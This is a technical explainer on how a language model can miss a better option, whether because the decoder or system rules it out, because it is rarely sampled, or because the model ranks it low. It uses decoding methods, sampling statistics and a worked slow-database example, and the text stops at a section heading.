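# What it means for a language model to be unaware of a better option

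## Three ways a language model can miss a better option

A language model is a computer program that takes a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Chat systems such as ChatGPT and Claude run such a model repeatedly to write their answers one piece at a time. People ask these systems which car to buy, how to repair a program or how to prove a theorem, and sometimes the answer is passable but leaves out a better option.

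When a language model misses a better option, an observer may say that it was unaware of the option. This can describe three different situations. The system may be unable to output the option, it may be able to but almost never do so, or the model may rank the option low even when someone has put it in the prompt. A remedy for one situation can be useless in another. For example, a user who asks the same question a thousand times has a fair chance of finding an option that appears once in a thousand answers, but cannot find one that the system is unable to output. Economists use "unaware" only for a lack of conception, which *Unawareness* (Schipper, 2014) contrasts with a lack of information.

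### From tokens to strings

Models read and write *tokens*, which are words or fragments of words. Aboulalaâ (2026), in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models*, puts the size of a typical vocabulary, the full list of tokens, at the order of ten thousand to a hundred thousand. Given the text so far, the model computes one number for each token in the vocabulary, the token's *logit*. A logit can be any real number, so a function called the *softmax* converts the logits into probabilities. If $z_v$ is the logit of token $v$, then

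$$P(v) = \frac{e^{z_v}}{\sum_{u} e^{z_u}},$$

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The probabilities add up to one, so a token can gain probability only at the expense of others. And since $e^{z}$ is positive for every finite $z$, the softmax never gives a token a probability of exactly zero.

The probability of a whole string is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each computed with the prompt $x$ and all the earlier tokens in view:

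$$P(w_1, \dots, w_m \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{m} P(w_t \mid x, w_1, \dots, w_{t-1}).$$

If "add" has probability 0.1 as the first token, "an" has 0.8 after it and "index" has 0.5 after both, the string "add an index" has probability 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.04. This product shrinks quickly as strings get longer. A string of ten tokens with a probability of 0.45 each comes up about once in 2,900 attempts, even if each token was the most likely one at its step. But the product is never zero, because none of its factors is. Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) conclude in *The Invisible Leash?* that every finite answer the generation rules permit has a positive probability as long as nothing masks the softmax, but that many correct answers have such low probability that they are effectively invisible in a finite number of samples.

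### Decoders

At each step the model produces a probability for each possible token, and a separate rule, the *decoder*, uses these probabilities to choose one. *Beyond Tokens* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such rules, uses "decoding" for the procedures that turn a model's output distributions into output sequences. The common decoders are simple.

*Greedy* decoding always takes the most probable token. It is deterministic, but it may not find the most probable string, because a less likely first token can lead to a very likely continuation. *Full sampling* draws each token at random with the probability the softmax gave it. *Temperature* is a number $T$ by which the decoder divides every logit before applying the softmax. A temperature below 1 shifts probability towards the leading tokens, and one above 1 makes the probabilities more even. *Top-k* sampling keeps only the $k$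 most probable tokens and rescales their probabilities to sum to one. *Top-p* sampling, which Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) introduced in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose total probability reaches $p$, so the number of tokens kept varies from step to step.

For example, a model with a vocabulary of only four tokens might be given the prompt "The soup needs more". The table gives each token's chance of coming next (rounded).

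| Decoder | salt | time | pepper | lemon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full sampling (temperature 1) | 0.500 | 0.300 | 0.150 | 0.050 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.685 | 0.247 | 0.062 | 0.007 |
| Temperature 2 | 0.379 | 0.294 | 0.208 | 0.120 |
| Greedy | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-k with k = 2 | 0.625 | 0.375 | 0 | 0 |
| Top-p with p = 0.9 | 0.526 | 0.316 | 0.158 | 0 |

Changing the temperature makes "lemon" more or less likely but never impossible. Greedy decoding, top-k and top-p do remove tokens, and removing a single token gives probability zero to every string that needs it at that point. The *support* is the set of outputs with probability above zero under a given model, prompt and decoder.

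Engineers accept the loss of any good option that starts in the tail because cutting off the tail protects the text from implausible tokens. Aboulalaâ supposes that these tokens together hold about 3 percent of the probability at each step. Over 500 tokens, full sampling would then almost certainly pick at least one of them, and the model would have to continue from it.

Users of the strongest commercial models often cannot control how the model samples tokens. OpenAI asks developers, in its guide *Using GPT-6*, to remove the settings for temperature and top-p, and any request for token probabilities, unless they have switched off the model's reasoning, which GPT-6 Astra does not allow. Anthropic gives a similar instruction for temperature, top-p and top-k in its *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide*. An outsider can collect and count answers from these models, but cannot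 look up a token's probability or choose how the system treats unlikely tokens.

### Options and the criterion for "better"

Someone who wants advice cares about the course of action and hardly at all about the wording. "Add an index", "create an index on the date column" and "that column needs indexing" are three strings and, in the right context, one piece of advice. An *option* is therefore a course of action or an answer, identified by its meaning, and its probability is the sum over all the strings that express it:

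$$P(o \mid x) = \sum_{s \in S_o} P(s \mid x),$$

where $S_o$ is the set of strings that express option $o$. Wagner and Abend (2025), in *What do Language Model Probabilities Represent?*, use the same sum. After the words "Paris is the capital of", the probability of the answer France is the total for all continuations that amount to "France". If the model writes out its reasoning before it answers, the strings include the reasoning, and the sum takes in every line of reasoning that ends in the option.

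Adding up the probabilities of every phrasing of an option can change which option ranks first. Suppose one option has a single phrasing with probability 0.2 and another has five phrasings with probability 0.1 each. The most likely string belongs to the first option, but the second option is more probable overall, at 0.5 to 0.2. *Surface Form Competition* (Holtzman, West and colleagues, 2021) found that this is a practical problem in multiple-choice tests that score one string per answer. "Computer" and "PC" split probability between them, so the correct answer can lose to a wrong one with fewer alternative wordings. *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy* (2023) states a limit on this effect. Strings outside the list of answers cannot change the winner as long as their combined probability is smaller than the gap between the top two answers on the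 list.

An option can be phrased in too many ways to list. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) handles this by sampling several answers, grouping those that mean the same thing, and adding up the likelihoods within each group. The grouping requires judgement. For example, advice to index the wrong column also contains the words "add an index", so an evaluator has to decide before counting whether it expresses the option in question.

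Calling an option "better" requires the same kind of decision. Hallak, Ziser and Chechik (2026), in *Can LLMs Give Good Product Advice?*, imagine a parent who wants a family car with six seats for at most $20,000, either an SUV or a minivan, preferably cheap to run. A five-seat car is clearly wrong, but if two minivans are both suitable, neither may be better until someone decides how much running costs matter relative to space. If the products people recommended online are treated as the right answers, a model's score depends heavily on how matches are counted. Hallak and colleagues compared recommendations from seven models with the products named in online replies to the same requests. The models matched the top-weighted product in 3.7 to 10.3 percent of cases, depending on the model and the type of product, and matched any product named in the replies in 14.7 to 27.4 percent. Both counts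 used the same recommendations, and neither establishes whether the car suits the parent.

Direct checks are more reliable, but the facts they need are often missing. When Hallak and colleagues tested 3,129 car recommendations against the buyers' explicit requirements for drivetrain or transmission, they confirmed that 356 met the requirements and 34 violated them. They could not settle most of the rest. A *better option*, then, is one that scores higher than the model's choice on a criterion the evaluator stated in advance. The criterion must be stated in advance because an evaluator with a favourite could otherwise look for a measure on which it wins.

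### The three senses

With these terms each sense takes one sentence.

- An option is *unsupported* if every string that expresses it has probability zero under the model, prompt and decoder in use.
- An option is *rarely sampled* if its probability under that model, prompt and decoder is positive, but so small that the option is unlikely to appear within the *sampling budget*, the number of independent outputs that someone draws for one prompt.
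- An option is *low-ranked* if someone puts it in front of the model and the model still fails to place it at or near the top.

The evaluator has to choose numbers for "unlikely" and "near." Similarly, Wu and colleagues count a question as within a model's reach only if the chance of a correct answer exceeds a set threshold under a stated decoding protocol.

All three depend on more than the option and the model. Whether an option is unsupported depends on the model, the prompt and the decoder, so replacing top-p with full sampling can make the option available again without changing the model. The prompt matters because it changes every later probability. Wagner and Abend distinguish the unfinished sentence "Paris is the capital of" from the question "What country is Paris the capital of?" and from the same question preceded by solved examples, and they treat the results as separate distributions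 over answers. Whether an option is rarely sampled depends on the model, the prompt, the decoder and the number of samples drawn. If an option appears once in a thousand answers, a user who asks once will probably not see it, while a laboratory that draws a hundred thousand samples should see it about a hundred times.

Whether an option ranks low depends on the other options listed and how the question is asked. Hallak and colleagues had six models compare their own car recommendation with an alternative from the online replies, and presented each pair in both orders. Llama-8B, the least consistent model, chose whichever car came first in 94 of 367 trials (25.6 percent). It makes little sense to say that the model ranked one car higher in those trials.

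The length and content of the list matter too. In *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026) studied Jev, a commercial model that returns a probability for each option on a list instead of writing text. They took cases in which the right answer and one wrong answer both had a real share of the probability, added a third option and measured how the odds between the original two changed. The odds typically shifted by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7, more than random variation between runs could explain. Even a third option with almost no probability shifted them. For Qwen3.5-4B-Base, a small language model that read the list in its prompt, the typical shift was a factor of 2 to 3. Larger language models may well be steadier, and clear-cut cases should shift less than contested ones.

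Rajput and colleagues also asked Jev a separate yes-or-no question about each option, and the answers hardly depended on the other options. But the option with the highest "yes" was the right one 8.7 percentage points less often than the option ranked first in a list. A claim that a model ranks something low is therefore incomplete without the list and the question.

For a fixed model, prompt and decoder, an option cannot be both unsupported and rarely sampled, because its probability is either zero or positive. Low rank is a separate matter that concerns how the model compares options someone has supplied. An option the model never writes unprompted could still rank first or last in that comparison. Hallak and colleagues separate generating an option from ranking it for the same reason in their analysis of product advice, where a model may fail to name a suitable product, or name it but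 choose another.

### A slow database report

In this invented example, one miss can fall under any of the three senses. A company's database has become slow at producing a report on this month's orders. The orders table has millions of rows and no index on the date column, so the database reads the whole table every time. An index is a sorted lookup structure that would take the database straight to the rows it needs. An employee describes the problem to a language model and asks how to speed up the report. Under full sampling at temperature 1, the model's answers divide among four options.

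| Option | What it involves | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Larger server | Buy a faster machine | 0.60 |
| Caching | Store the finished report and show the stored copy | 0.30 |
| Rewriting the query | Ask the database for the same data in a more efficient way | 0.0998 |
| Adding the missing index | Build the lookup structure on the date column | 0.0002 |

To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose that the first token of the answer settles which option follows, and that each option has one opening token of its own. An option's probability, summed over all its phrasings, is then the same as the probability of its opening token. The criterion is the time the database needs to build the report from current data, and on that criterion the index is best. (Someone who cared only about how fast the page loads for the second visitor of the day might reasonably favour caching.)

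The employee asks once, and the model recommends a larger server. Suppose first that the provider's decoder cuts off improbable tokens, including the opening token of the index option. The index is then unsupported, and the employee would never see it, however many times they repeated the question. The figure of 0.0002 describes the model before the decoder makes this cut.

If the provider uses full sampling instead, the index keeps its probability of 0.0002, or two answers in ten thousand, so it is a rarely sampled option for anyone who asks once or ten times.

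Or a colleague may already have suggested the index. If the employee lists all four options in the prompt and asks the model to rank them by how fast the report would run, and the model puts the index last, then the index is low-ranked. This ranking could not have been predicted from the table, because 0.0002 is the probability that the model proposes an index unprompted. The same model might have ranked the index first once it was on the list. The original answer, "buy a larger server", is the same in every case.

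## Options that cannot be produced at all

A simple objection to the idea of an unsupported option is that a language model can in principle write any finite string, and therefore any option, because the softmax never outputs an exact zero. On this view, an evaluator who reports an unsupported option has merely stopped sampling too early.

The premise is right, and training pushes models the same way. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022), in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing*, explain why. For each word in the training text, the model's error score is $-\log P$, where $P$ is the probability it gave that word, and this score grows without limit as $P$ approaches zero. A single word that the model had ruled out would therefore cost an infinite amount. Developers also often train on each text only once, so the model keeps meeting new text and scores best by leaving a little probability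 on every word. Hewitt and colleagues picture the result as a mixture of the true distribution of language and a nearly uniform one. (Rounding is an exception. In 32-bit arithmetic, a token whose logit is more than about 104 below the highest gets a probability of exactly zero.)

But users seldom receive text sampled directly from the softmax. Other parts of the system process its output first, and several of them set some tokens' probabilities to zero.

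### Where exact zeros come from

Top-k, top-p and greedy decoding all do the same thing at each step. They keep a set $A_t$ of tokens, discard the rest and rescale:

$$P_{\text{cut}}(v \mid x, w_{<t}) = \begin{cases} P(v \mid x, w_{<t}) / Z_t & \text{if } v \in A_t, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise,} \end{cases}$$

where $w_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written and $Z_t$ is the total probability of the tokens in $A_t$. Greedy decoding is the extreme case, with one token in the set. It leaves a single string with probability 1 and gives every other string probability 0.

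In the example of the slow database report, adding the missing index had a probability of 0.0002. Top-p sampling with $p = 0.95$ adds up the options' probabilities, starting with the most likely. The total goes from 0.60 to 0.90 to 0.9998, which passes 0.95, so sampling is limited to the first three options and excludes adding the index.

| Option | Full sampling | Top-p 0.95 | Top-p 0.90 |
|---|---|---|---|
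| Larger server | 0.6000 | 0.6001 | 0.6667 |
| Caching | 0.3000 | 0.3001 | 0.3333 |
| Rewriting the query | 0.0998 | 0.0998 | 0 |
| Adding the missing index | 0.0002 | 0 | 0 |

The decoder would keep the index as an option only if $p$ were above 0.9998. At $p = 0.90$, it also excludes the option of rewriting the query, which full sampling would propose about one time in ten.

This calculation assumes that one opening token settles the option. Real cut-offs act token by token, and no decoder of this kind computes an option's total probability. A token always survives top-p if its own probability is above $1 - p$, because the tokens ranked above it then add up to less than $p$. A string that needs three tokens of probability 0.06 each, and is certain after that, has a total probability of about 0.0002, the same as the index, yet top-p 0.95 never removes it. The same cut-off does remove an option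 with a probability of 0.04 at the first token if some other opening token has a probability of 0.96. An option is unsupported only if every string that expresses it contains a token that the cut-off removes, so an option with many wordings has many chances to survive.

Format masks also set some probabilities to zero. Developers often need output that another program can read, so at each step they have the decoder set the logits of all tokens that can't lead to a valid result to minus infinity. The softmax turns these into probabilities of exactly zero. If the field for the recommended fix allows only "server", "cache" and "rewrite", the model cannot recommend the index, even if it would otherwise have given it a probability of 0.99.

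Length limits also make long strings impossible to produce. If a system stops the model after 200 tokens, the model cannot complete an answer that needs 300. When the limit includes the model's written reasoning, it can rule out even a one-word option, because every line of reasoning that ends in that word may be too long.

Fixed lists of tools matter most for agents, which are systems that use a language model to take actions. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, describe an agent as a loop in which the model writes text, a program parses the text into an action, and the result of the action goes into the next prompt. Their running example is a customer-support agent with tools for looking up an account, making a refund, issuing a credit and passing the case to a human. If a developer removes the credit tool, the model can still write that the customer deserves a credit, but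 no text it writes will issue one. The probability of an action is the sum over the outputs that the program turns into that action,

$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_{s \,:\, \text{parse}(s) = a} P(s \mid x),$$

and this sum is zero when there are no such outputs. An evaluator therefore has to say whether the option is to recommend something or to do it. An agent that can resize the server but cannot change the database may recommend an index and be unable to build it.

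### Why decoders cut off unlikely tokens

Masks and tool lists have obvious purposes. A cut-off keeps implausible tokens out of the text, but it also excludes some good options that begin with low-probability tokens. Two papers describe both effects more precisely.

Finlayson, Hewitt and colleagues prove in *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* that dropping low-probability tokens can guarantee that a decoder never picks a token that could not come next. Let $p^*_i$ be the true probability that token $i$ comes next and $\hat p_i$ the model's estimate. Suppose the model never underestimates a token's log-probability by more than $\delta$, so that $\hat p_i \ge e^{-\delta} p^*_i$ for every token. The true probabilities of the tokens that could come next sum to 1, so the model gives those tokens at least $e^{-\delta}$ in total. That leaves at most $1 - e^{-\delta}$ for any token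 with $p^*_i = 0$, so a decoder that keeps only tokens with probabilities above $1 - e^{-\delta}$ never picks one. If the model always gives a token at least 95 percent of its true probability, a threshold of 0.05 is enough.

The guarantee is only that bad tokens are excluded. Finlayson and colleagues point out that thresholds necessarily discard some possible tokens too. When the model ranks a bad token above a good one, no threshold can remove the bad one and keep the good one. They also concede that it is not entirely clear what the "true" distribution of a language is, and use the distribution behind internet text as a stand-in. That distribution is a weak standard for advice, because the best repair for this database may be one that few people online ever suggest.

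Hewitt and colleagues show that top-p 0.95, a common setting, can remove reasonable continuations. They used GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. When a document began with "My name", GPT-2 gave "is" a probability of 0.96, so top-p 0.95 kept "is" and removed every alternative, including "was" and the possessive ending. After "Donald" it kept only "Trump". A word with a probability of 4 percent can be removed this way, although that is 2,000 times the probability it would have if all 50,000 words in the vocabulary were equally likely.

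Their replacement, *η-sampling*, keeps every word with a probability above

$$\eta = \min\left(\varepsilon, \sqrt{\varepsilon}\, e^{-h}\right),$$

where $\varepsilon$ is a small number that the developer picks and $h$ is the entropy, a measure of how evenly the probability is spread. The threshold falls when many words are plausible, and it is never higher than $\varepsilon$. Human raters found long documents written this way more plausible than those from top-p. It would still not rescue the index. The smallest $\varepsilon$ that Hewitt and colleagues tried was 0.0003, which gives a threshold of 0.0003 in the database example, and the index has 0.0002.

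A cut-off also helps keep a model from picking words it can't continue from sensibly. Hewitt and colleagues showed this problem in a simple model that predicts each word from the previous four, after mixing in a small uniform probability for every word. Its text turned to nonsense as soon as it picked a word that had never followed the previous four in its data, because the data had no examples of how to continue. Neural models cope better with unfamiliar text, but the same thing can happen to them in a milder form.

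### Strings that no prompt brings out

So far the prompt has stayed fixed, but a different prompt can change which tokens remain. In *How Many Different Outputs Can a Transformer Generate?*, Meyer, Michelessa and colleagues (2026) partly answer whether there are outputs that no prompt can produce. Their answer applies to transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models.

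A transformer turns each token of the prompt into an *embedding*, a list of $d$ numbers. Meyer and colleagues allow the prompt to be any $m$ such lists, whether or not they correspond to real tokens. These *soft prompts* include every ordinary prompt of $m$ tokens, so if no soft prompt produces a string, no ordinary prompt of that length does either. They also assume that the model has a finite precision $\varepsilon$ and cannot distinguish two inputs closer together than that. Let $\mathcal{E}^m_{\mathbf t}$ be the set of soft prompts of length $m$ from which greedy decoding outputs the string $\mathbf t$. The string is *accessible* with prompt length $m$ if this set contains some soft prompt $X$ and every soft prompt within $\varepsilon/2$ of it.

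If all embeddings lie within a distance $r$ of the origin, the number of accessible strings of a given length is at most

$$\left(1 + \frac{2r}{\varepsilon}\right)^{dm}.$$

Greedy decoding is deterministic, so each distinguishable prompt yields only one string of a given length, and the proof bounds the number of strings by counting these prompts. A soft prompt is a point in a space of $dm$ dimensions, inside a ball of radius $r$. Small balls of radius $\varepsilon/2$ around the distinguishable prompts do not overlap, and they all fit inside a ball of radius $r + \varepsilon/2$. Volume in this space grows with the $dm$-th power of the radius, so the number of small balls is at most $\left(\frac{r + \varepsilon/2}{\varepsilon/2}\right)^{dm}$, which is the bound.

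With a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens there are $|V|^n$ strings of length $n$. They outnumber the accessible ones as soon as

$$n > \frac{d \,\ln(1 + 2r/\varepsilon)}{\ln |V|}\; m.$$

The length at which some strings must become inaccessible therefore grows in proportion to the length of the prompt. Beyond that length, each additional token divides the largest possible share of accessible strings by $|V|$. In a toy model with $d = 2$, $r = 1$, $\varepsilon = 0.5$ and a vocabulary of ten tokens, prompts of length one can produce at most $5^2 = 25$ outputs, so at least 75 of the 100 two-token strings and at least 975 of the 1,000 three-token strings are inaccessible. Prompts of length two raise the limit to 625. Under a stronger assumption about precision, which Meyer and colleagues call non-trivial, a single finite limit holds for prompts of every length.

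They tested the prediction on small open models with 160 million to 3 billion parameters. For each target string, they kept the model fixed and adjusted a soft prompt until greedy decoding reproduced the string exactly or the search failed. The success rate stayed high up to a certain string length, then fell sharply. In the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen-2.5, the length at which half of the attempts succeeded rose almost linearly with prompt length, for prompts of one to five vectors. The search could reproduce longer strings when they were passages from books than when they were random tokens. The theory allowed strings 7.8 to 20.4 times as long as the search achieved, depending on the model. A more careful estimate of the space the embeddings occupy, and of how unequally the tokens divide it, reduced this to 4.6 to 10.8 times. Some of the remaining gap may be due to the search,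 which can fail even when a suitable prompt exists.

Accessibility is defined using greedy decoding, so an inaccessible string is not necessarily unsupported. Meyer and colleagues note that the probability of sampling an inaccessible string cannot be above 50 percent. A product of probabilities is never larger than any of its factors, so if a string has a probability above 0.5, every token in it has a probability above 0.5 at its step. Each token is then the most likely one, and greedy decoding would output the string. This argument does not rule out an inaccessible string with a probability of 0.4, or of one in a billion. Meyer and colleagues also write in their introduction that no inference strategy can make the model generate inaccessible strings. That claim is too strong, since full sampling gives each of them a positive probability.

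Jiang and Haghtalab (2025), in *On Surjectivity of Neural Networks*, reach what looks like the opposite conclusion. They prove that common transformers are *surjective*, meaning that every possible output has some input that leads to it. Each layer in a modern transformer has the form $g(x) = x + f(N(x))$, where $N$ rescales its input to stay within a fixed size. To produce a target $y$, one needs an $x$ with $x = y - f(N(x))$. Since $N(x)$ is bounded, $f(N(x))$ is never longer than some number $M$, so the right-hand side maps a ball of radius $\lVert y \rVert + M + 1$ into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous map from a ball into itself leaves at least one point where it was, and that point is the required $x$. Each layer is therefore surjective, and so is a stack of them.

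Jiang and Haghtalab tried this on GPT-2 with 20 sentences from 2025 *New York Times* articles, which GPT-2 could not have seen in training, and 25 strings of random words. They found input embeddings for all 45 targets.

Both results can hold because they describe different procedures. Jiang and Haghtalab choose one input embedding for every position of the output and read the whole sentence from the last layer. Meyer and colleagues choose $m$ embeddings, and the model then continues from its own tokens. If the input is as long as the output, the counting bound excludes nothing in a realistic model. With $d = 1{,}000$, a vocabulary of 100,000 and $r$ at least as large as $\varepsilon$, the bound can exclude strings only when they are more than 90 times as long as the prompt. Jiang and Haghtalab also allow embeddings of any size, with exact precision.

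Jiang and Haghtalab prove that surjectivity fails when the model takes its own output as input. Each layer adds only a bounded amount to the vector it receives at a position. If the first output vector becomes the next input, the second output vector must therefore lie within a fixed distance of the first, and the model cannot produce pairs that are further apart.

Their positive result also assumes direct control of the embeddings, which a person typing a prompt does not have. *Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (2026) proves that *activation steering*, in which a researcher adds a vector to the model's internal state, almost surely puts the model into states that no prompt produces. Such a state may still lead to an output that some prompt would also produce.

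These limits hardly matter for missed advice. They concern exact strings that are long relative to the prompt, while an option can usually be stated briefly and in many ways. If a user types "repeat after me: add an index", the model will normally repeat the words.

### Tokens that can never rank first

An older worry about greedy decoding concerned single tokens. At the end of its computation the model has a vector $h$ of $d$ numbers, and it obtains the logit of token $i$ by multiplying $h$ with a weight vector $w_i$ that belongs to that token. If $w_i$ lies inside the shape spanned by the other weight vectors, it is a weighted average of them. Its logit is then the same weighted average of their logits, and an average cannot exceed all the numbers that go into it. Such a token never ranks first, whatever the prompt. (Some models add a constant to each logit, which complicates the picture.)

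Researchers reported evidence of this in small language models in 2020. *Low-Rank Softmax Can Have Unargmaxable Classes in Theory but Rarely in Practice* (Grivas, Bogoychev and Lopez, 2022) then developed an exact test and applied it to 7 language models and 143 translation models. Thirteen of the translation models and none of the language models had tokens that could never rank first. These tokens were rare and mostly noise. Greedy decoding would never output them, but sampling from the full distribution could.

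The same geometry also limits which distributions over tokens the model can represent, because $d$ is much smaller than the vocabulary. This limit is called the *softmax bottleneck*. Two papers from 2026 suggest that it has little effect on the most likely tokens. *The Softmax Bottleneck Does Not Limit the Probabilities of the Most Likely Tokens* (Basri and Jacobs, 2026) shows that even random weight vectors allow accurate probabilities for a fairly large number of top tokens. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) adds that two dimensions are enough in theory to get the top token and its probability right, and looks for the bottleneck's harm in training instead. Neither result guarantees accurate probabilities for unlikely tokens, and a neglected option may start with one. The bottleneck could make such a token's probability too low, but not zero.

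### The model or the system

A decoder can remove an option to which the model itself gives some probability. Greedy decoding, for example, gives probability zero to every string but one, and it would be odd to conclude that the model is unaware of all the others. Hydari and Iqbal use separate symbols for the model's probabilities and the decoding procedure applied to them.

A zero probability from top-p sampling also depends on the model. The decoder removed the index because the model gave it a probability of 0.0002, and another model with the same decoder might have kept it. *The Truncation Blind Spot* (2026) defines a text generator as a model paired with a decoding strategy, and calls a token unreachable only for a given pair. A missing tool is different, since no change to the model's probabilities would supply it. The distinction between model and decoder makes no practical difference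 to a customer who can change neither, because the product cannot give the answer.

When a system has zero probability of producing an option, it makes sense to attribute that to the whole system and then name the part whose replacement would make the option possible. For example, an engineer can check and act on the claim "This product cannot recommend an index because its output format has no value for it." It would be false in the same case to say that the model does not know about indexes.

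### Finding a zero and removing it

Sampling cannot establish that an option has zero probability, because an option that never appears may just be very rare. The evaluator has to inspect the system, starting with the tool list, the permitted output format and the length limit, since these often show without any computation whether the option can be produced.

To test whether a cut-off rules out an option, the evaluator gives the model the prompt followed by the target string, records the probabilities at each position and checks whether the decoder would have kept the string's next token. The numbers below are invented for a version of the database example in which several options can start with the same word.

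| Token | Probability | Total probability of tokens ranked above it | Kept by top-p 0.95? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add | 0.08 | 0.71 | Yes |
| an | 0.004 | 0.97 | No |
| index | 0.50 | 0 | Yes |

The second token makes the whole string impossible, but this rules out only one wording, and "Index the date column" might pass. Proving that the option is unsupported means ruling out every wording, because the option is supported if even one survives every step. That is easy when the option needs a tool that is missing and hard when the only obstacle is top-p. *The Truncation Blind Spot* proposes an exclusion rate, calculated on text that people wrote, to measure how much a decoder removes in general. The test needs the model's token probabilities, which the makers of the strongest commercial models often withhold. With those models, an outsider can check the format and the tools but can usually only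 guess about cut-offs.

The remedy depends on what blocks the option. A developer can raise $p$ or switch to full sampling, add a free-text field to the format, allow longer answers, or supply the missing tool. A new prompt sometimes gets around a sampling cut-off by making the token likely enough for the decoder to keep, but it cannot get past a mask or create a tool. Drawing more samples does not help, because the option has probability zero on every draw.

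Giving an option a nonzero probability may not be enough to make it appear. If the provider in the database example switches from top-p 0.95 to full sampling, the index's probability rises from zero to 0.0002, and an employee would have to ask about 5,000 times, on average, to see it once.

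## Options too improbable to turn up in sampling

An employee who needs 5,000 attempts on average to see the index may get it on the third attempt or still be waiting after the ten-thousandth. If one answer contains an option with probability $p$, it misses the option with probability $1-p$, and $n$ independent answers all miss it with probability $(1-p)^n$. The chance that the option appears at least once is therefore

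$$1 - (1-p)^n.$$

For the index, $p$ is 0.0002. The probability that it appears in none of 1,000 answers is $0.9998^{1000} \approx 0.82$, so it has about an 18 percent chance of appearing at least once. For a 95 percent chance, the employee needs $n = \ln 0.05 / \ln 0.9998$, or about 15,000 answers.

| Answers drawn | p = 0.01 | p = 0.0002 (the index) | p = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 0.02% | 0.0001% |
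| 10 | 9.6% | 0.2% | 0.001% |
| 100 | 63% | 2% | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 18% | 0.1% |
| 5,000 | over 99.9% | 63% | 0.5% |
| 15,000 | over 99.9% | 95% | 1.5% |

The formula holds only if every answer starts from the same prompt. If the employee asks again in the same conversation, the earlier answers become part of the prompt and $p$ changes. A chat product that remembers past conversations can cause the same problem.

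### Where rarity begins

The chance of seeing an option rises smoothly with $p$, so there is no natural cutoff below which a probability is negligible. With 1,000 answers, the chance is 5 percent at $p = 0.00005$ and 95 percent at $p = 0.003$. Sampling more answers lowers both values of $p$, but the upper one stays about 58 times the lower.

An evaluator therefore has to choose a budget $n$ and a chance $\delta$ below which an option counts as unlikely to appear. The option is then rarely sampled if

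$$0 < p < 1 - (1-\delta)^{1/n}.$$

With $\delta = 0.5$, the upper limit is about $0.7/n$. The probability of the index is below the limit for a budget of 1,000 answers, where the limit is 0.0007, and above it for a budget of 10,000, where the limit is 0.00007. The answers in a budget can also go to different people. If a million people send the prompt once each, about 200 of them will get an answer that mentions the index.

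Costs can also set the cut-off. If finding the option is worth $V$, each answer costs $c$ to generate and check, and the check is reliable, then one more answer has an expected gain of $pV - c$, so sampling pays as long as $p > c/V$. Anthropic charges $40 per million output tokens for Claude Fable 5.2, so a 500-token answer costs 2 cents. If a faster report is worth $1,000 and a program can test each suggestion at almost no cost, sampling pays for any option with a probability above 0.00002, which includes the index. If an engineer has to spend a dollar's worth of time on each answer, the cut-off rises to about 0.001, and the index falls below it.

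### Counting answers

The employee doesn't know $p$, but the most direct way to estimate it is to draw $n$ answers, count the $c$ answers that contain the option, and divide $c$ by $n$. The typical relative error of this estimate is about $1/\sqrt{np}$, where $np$ is the expected number of hits. For the index, 20,000 answers give four expected hits and an error of around 50 percent. Reducing the error to 10 percent takes half a million answers.

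Someone also has to decide which answers count as hits, and small mistakes matter a lot when hits are rare. If a program that sorts the answers accepts one in a thousand wrong ones, then 10,000 answers will yield about two real mentions of the index and ten false ones. Wu and colleagues used the language model GPT-4.1 to judge answers to factual questions, with at least 1,024 answers per question, and counted a question as within reach after a single accepted answer. A judge that accepted one in a thousand wrong answers would count 64 percent of the questions the model never answered correctly as within reach. GPT-4.1 may well be more accurate than that, but hits for rare options are worth checking by hand.

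If there are no hits, the estimate is zero, but the data are compatible with a range of probabilities. The usual upper bound is the value of $p$ at which $n$ misses in a row would have a chance of 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

If an option never appears in 1,000 answers, the upper bound on its probability is about 0.003 at 95 percent confidence. The index has a probability of 0.0002, so it would not appear in 82 percent of such runs. The same bound applies to the correct answers that never appeared in a study of factual questions with 1,000 samples each, discussed later in connection with recognition. Wu and colleagues drew up to 16,384 answers for some of their tasks, and a question with no correct answer in that many samples could still have a success rate of about 0.0002.

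For tasks with a checkable answer, researchers usually report *pass@k*, the share of problems for which at least one of $k$ sampled outputs is correct. They could draw exactly $k$ outputs per problem and see whether one is right, but the result would be noisy. It is better to draw a larger number $n$, count the correct ones $c$, and work out how often a random choice of $k$ from the $n$ would include a correct one:

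$$\widehat{\text{pass@}k} = 1 - \frac{\binom{n-c}{k}}{\binom{n}{k}}.$$

The fraction is the share of all possible groups of $k$ outputs that contain no correct one. Each group of $k$ is a set of independent draws, so the fraction equals $(1-p)^k$ on average and the estimate is unbiased. Substituting $c/n$ for $p$ in $1-(1-p)^k$ gives an estimate that is biased downwards. With one correct output in ten, the unbiased estimate of pass@5 is 0.50, while the substitution gives 0.41.

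An unbiased estimator is correct on average over many runs, but a single run can be far off. If $k = n = 1{,}000$, the estimator can only return 0 or 1. For the index, it would return 0 in 82 percent of runs and 1 in the rest, which averages to the correct 18 percent. The estimator also cannot be applied to more outputs than were drawn, because $k$ cannot exceed $n$.

A benchmark average is a poor guide to a model's success rate on any one question. On a leg-counting task, a base model that Wu and colleagues tested was right 4 percent of the time with one attempt per question and solved 40 percent of the questions with 1,024 attempts at each. If every question had a success rate of 4 percent, the model would have solved almost all of them in 1,024 attempts. Most of the questions must therefore have had far lower rates, and a few much higher ones.

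### Scoring a known string

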